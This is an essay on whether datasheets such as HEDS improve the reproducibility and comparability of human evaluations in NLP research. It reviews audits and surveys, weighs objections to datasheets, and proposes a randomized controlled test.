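Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers against 29 points from their own recommendations and found that the papers followed 27% of them on average. Adherence varied widely between points. Of the 66 papers, 84% reported results on several datasets, and more than 28% pointed out problems in a dataset. But only one added its findings to the dataset's documentation, so later users would have to discover the problems again. The audit covers practice before anyone could have adopted the recommendations, so it cannot show whether they later had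 an effect.

Reporting does seem to have improved over a longer period. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. In each task, people created data or judged a system's output, or researchers measured how well people performed. The model agreed with a set of human-checked labels about as well as human annotators agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 against 0.585). For each task, they calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. By this measure, reporting improved, but papers still often left out raters' training, language proficiency, pay and how well they agreed. The gaps were especially large in studies that evaluated models.

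This score counts every disclosed detail equally. A team could raise its score by reporting how it recruited and paid raters, while leaving coherence undefined. The improvement therefore doesn't show that criteria have become easier to compare.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers include a completed datasheet. Belz and Thomson report extensive use of HEDS, but mainly in the shared tasks. Mei et al. and Kunilovskaya et al. counted the details that papers report, which authors can provide with or without a datasheet.

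Researchers have a more favourable view of their own reporting habits. In the 2024 survey, 99 of the 149 respondents (66%) said they always or frequently publish full details of the human evaluations they report, including the interface and instructions. Thomson and colleagues attach this percentage to a different question in their text, but the answer counts show that it belongs to this one. People who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to respond, which may explain part of the gap between 66% and the rates that Ruan and colleagues and Mei and colleagues found. Some respondents may also think they publish full details when an outsider would disagree.

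### Three possible benefits of documentation

Documentation could let other researchers repeat a study, let readers see that two studies differ, or lead researchers to choose better constructs. A datasheet could do one of these without doing the others.

The best evidence concerns attempts to repeat evaluations, and most of it shows how missing documentation hinders them. The failed search for repeatable experiments is one example. In the 2024 survey, 36 of the 108 respondents who had performed a human evaluation had also tried to recreate one, and 26 of those 36 had trouble getting full details of the design. Recording these details would remove a common obstacle, but it would not necessarily make the results agree. The shared tasks can't show whether it does, because all their experiments use datasheets and there are no repeats without them for comparison.

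There is also some evidence that recorded details help explain why results differ. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, gives the example of a fragment of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, for which seven weighings gave between 87.2 and 92 grams. Museum records show that staff removed dirt and corrosion in 1991, and the two readings of 92 grams seem to date from before then. Without that record, someone might have attributed the difference to the scales. CV* is about 2.6 for all seven readings but only about 0.5 for the five later ones.

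In *QRA++*, Belz uses 22 properties to describe how similar two evaluations are. Eighteen come from HEDS, including the number of evaluators, the exact question and the standard name of the criterion. In three sets of comparable experiments, how closely results agreed depended on how similar these properties were, as well as on the type of system and the evaluation method. This supports recording such properties, though Belz acknowledges that there is no objective basis yet for choosing these particular properties. The analysis also doesn't show that ordinary readers who receive a datasheet notice differences they would otherwise miss.

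None of these studies shows that documentation leads to better constructs. Ruan and colleagues found that most released guidelines were defective, so publishing guidelines does not guarantee that they are good. Completing a form might still lead a team to notice that it has not defined coherence and to write a definition. Researchers could test this by comparing teams' plans before and after they complete the form.

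### Objections to datasheets

The most obvious objection to datasheets is that they take time to complete. Belz and Thomson accept this, especially for a researcher's first form, but say that the time falls substantially with practice. They believe the gains in rigour and repeatability far outweigh the effort, though they measure neither.

Poor documentation also makes more work, mostly for people outside the original team. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that producing reliable labels of what 41 papers had reported took about €6,300 of staff time. This paid for several readers per paper and for settling their disagreements, but it could not recover anything the papers had left out. Belz and colleagues went through many rounds of emails about details the original teams could have written down at the time.

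This reply is strongest for evaluations that someone will want to repeat or compare, and these may be a minority. Of the 72 survey respondents who had performed a human evaluation but never tried to recreate one, 36 said they had not needed to and 37 said they lacked time. A reasonable expectation would be a short record from every paper and a full datasheet from those whose main claim depends on human ratings.

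Researchers may also wait until a paper is due to complete a form, and then rely on memory. Preregistration would preserve the intended design, but someone would still have to check whether the answers are accurate and specific. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete conference checklists themselves and reviewers rarely audit them.

Honest answers can also be too vague. Belz and colleagues found that authors could think they had covered everything in HEDS even though their descriptions allowed more than one interpretation. An answer such as "Raters received instructions" leaves out what the instructions were. Belz and colleagues suggest having a third party complete the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck. This adds work, but it directly tests whether an outsider can understand the record.

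A more serious problem is that researchers may gain little from documenting an evaluation well. Gehrmann and colleagues describe an "incentive mismatch" between careful evaluation and publishing new models. They also describe a vicious circle in which better metrics require released outputs and human ratings, but researchers who keep using familiar metrics have little reason to release them. These incentives add to the pressure for quick evaluations that Reiter described.

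Conferences could change these incentives, and some evidence suggests researchers would respond. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that the main computational linguistics conferences introduced in 2020. Papers reported more details, such as model settings and summary statistics, after the checklist was introduced, and submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because reviewers rewarded disclosure or because careful teams wrote better papers. In the 2024 survey, 64% of respondents said they would submit more reproduction papers if conferences reserved places for them, though fewer may actually do so.

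Changing the incentives to complete forms would not necessarily change which metrics researchers report. A team can complete every field and still choose BLEU because reviewers expect it. Conferences would also have to ask reviewers to consider whether the metric suits the stated criterion.

The last objection is that a precise record can make a poor construct seem sound. Suppose a team defines a summary's informativeness as its word count. The team could document the counting procedure perfectly, and anyone who repeated it on the same summaries would get the same scores. CV* would be 0 and *P* would be 1, but padding a summary with repeated text would raise its score. Repeating the evaluation more times or using a longer documentation form would not reveal the problem, because both concern how the team obtained the count.

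Defenders of documentation can fairly reply that a written definition is at least open to criticism, but this helps only if someone reads the record and acts on it. Reiter lists replicability and construct validity as separate unsolved problems, and the word-count example shows why progress on one doesn't necessarily bring progress on the other.

### What a controlled test would look like

No one seems to have run a controlled test of whether datasheets make evaluations more comparable. The available comparisons over time can't isolate the effect of a form, because when a conference introduces a checklist, reviewers' expectations, research topics and software change over the same period. Thomson and colleagues state that nobody yet knows whether ticking boxes on a checklist leads to better reproducibility. Between their 2022 and 2024 surveys, engagement in reproduction work and awareness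 of its importance rose significantly, but the rise in practices that make work easier to reproduce was not significant.

The multi-lab study that Belz and colleagues first planned would not have answered the question either. It would have varied the evaluators, their number and the complexity of the task, but every lab would have completed a datasheet, so there would have been no labs without one for comparison.

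A conference or funder could test this by randomly assigning half of the teams about to run human evaluations to complete a datasheet before collecting data. The other half would report as usual. Random assignment matters because teams that volunteer to complete datasheets are probably more careful anyway. Independent researchers would then try to write a full protocol for each study from its public materials, without contacting the original team.

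If 5% of ordinary studies were repeatable in this way and datasheets raised the share to 30%, about 35 studies in each group would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would require more studies. Two labs could then each repeat every study that had a usable protocol and compare their results using CV* and *P*. If payments to evaluators were at most $2,000 per repeat, they would total at most $280,000 for both labs to repeat all 70 studies. The actual total would be lower because studies without a usable protocol could not be repeated.

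Researchers could use the same studies to test the other two possible benefits. To see whether datasheets help readers notice differences, they could show people pairs of studies that use the same criterion name, with or without their datasheets, and ask whether both studies assess the same thing. Researchers would need a standard to check the answers against, such as the joint judgement of experts with access to all the materials.

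Testing for better constructs would require a measure on which teams cannot score higher merely by writing more. Researchers could have raters answer each team's question about fluent summaries that contain a wrong number. If datasheets lead teams to choose and define criteria better, accuracy scores should fall more often in the datasheet group, while fluency scores should stay the same.
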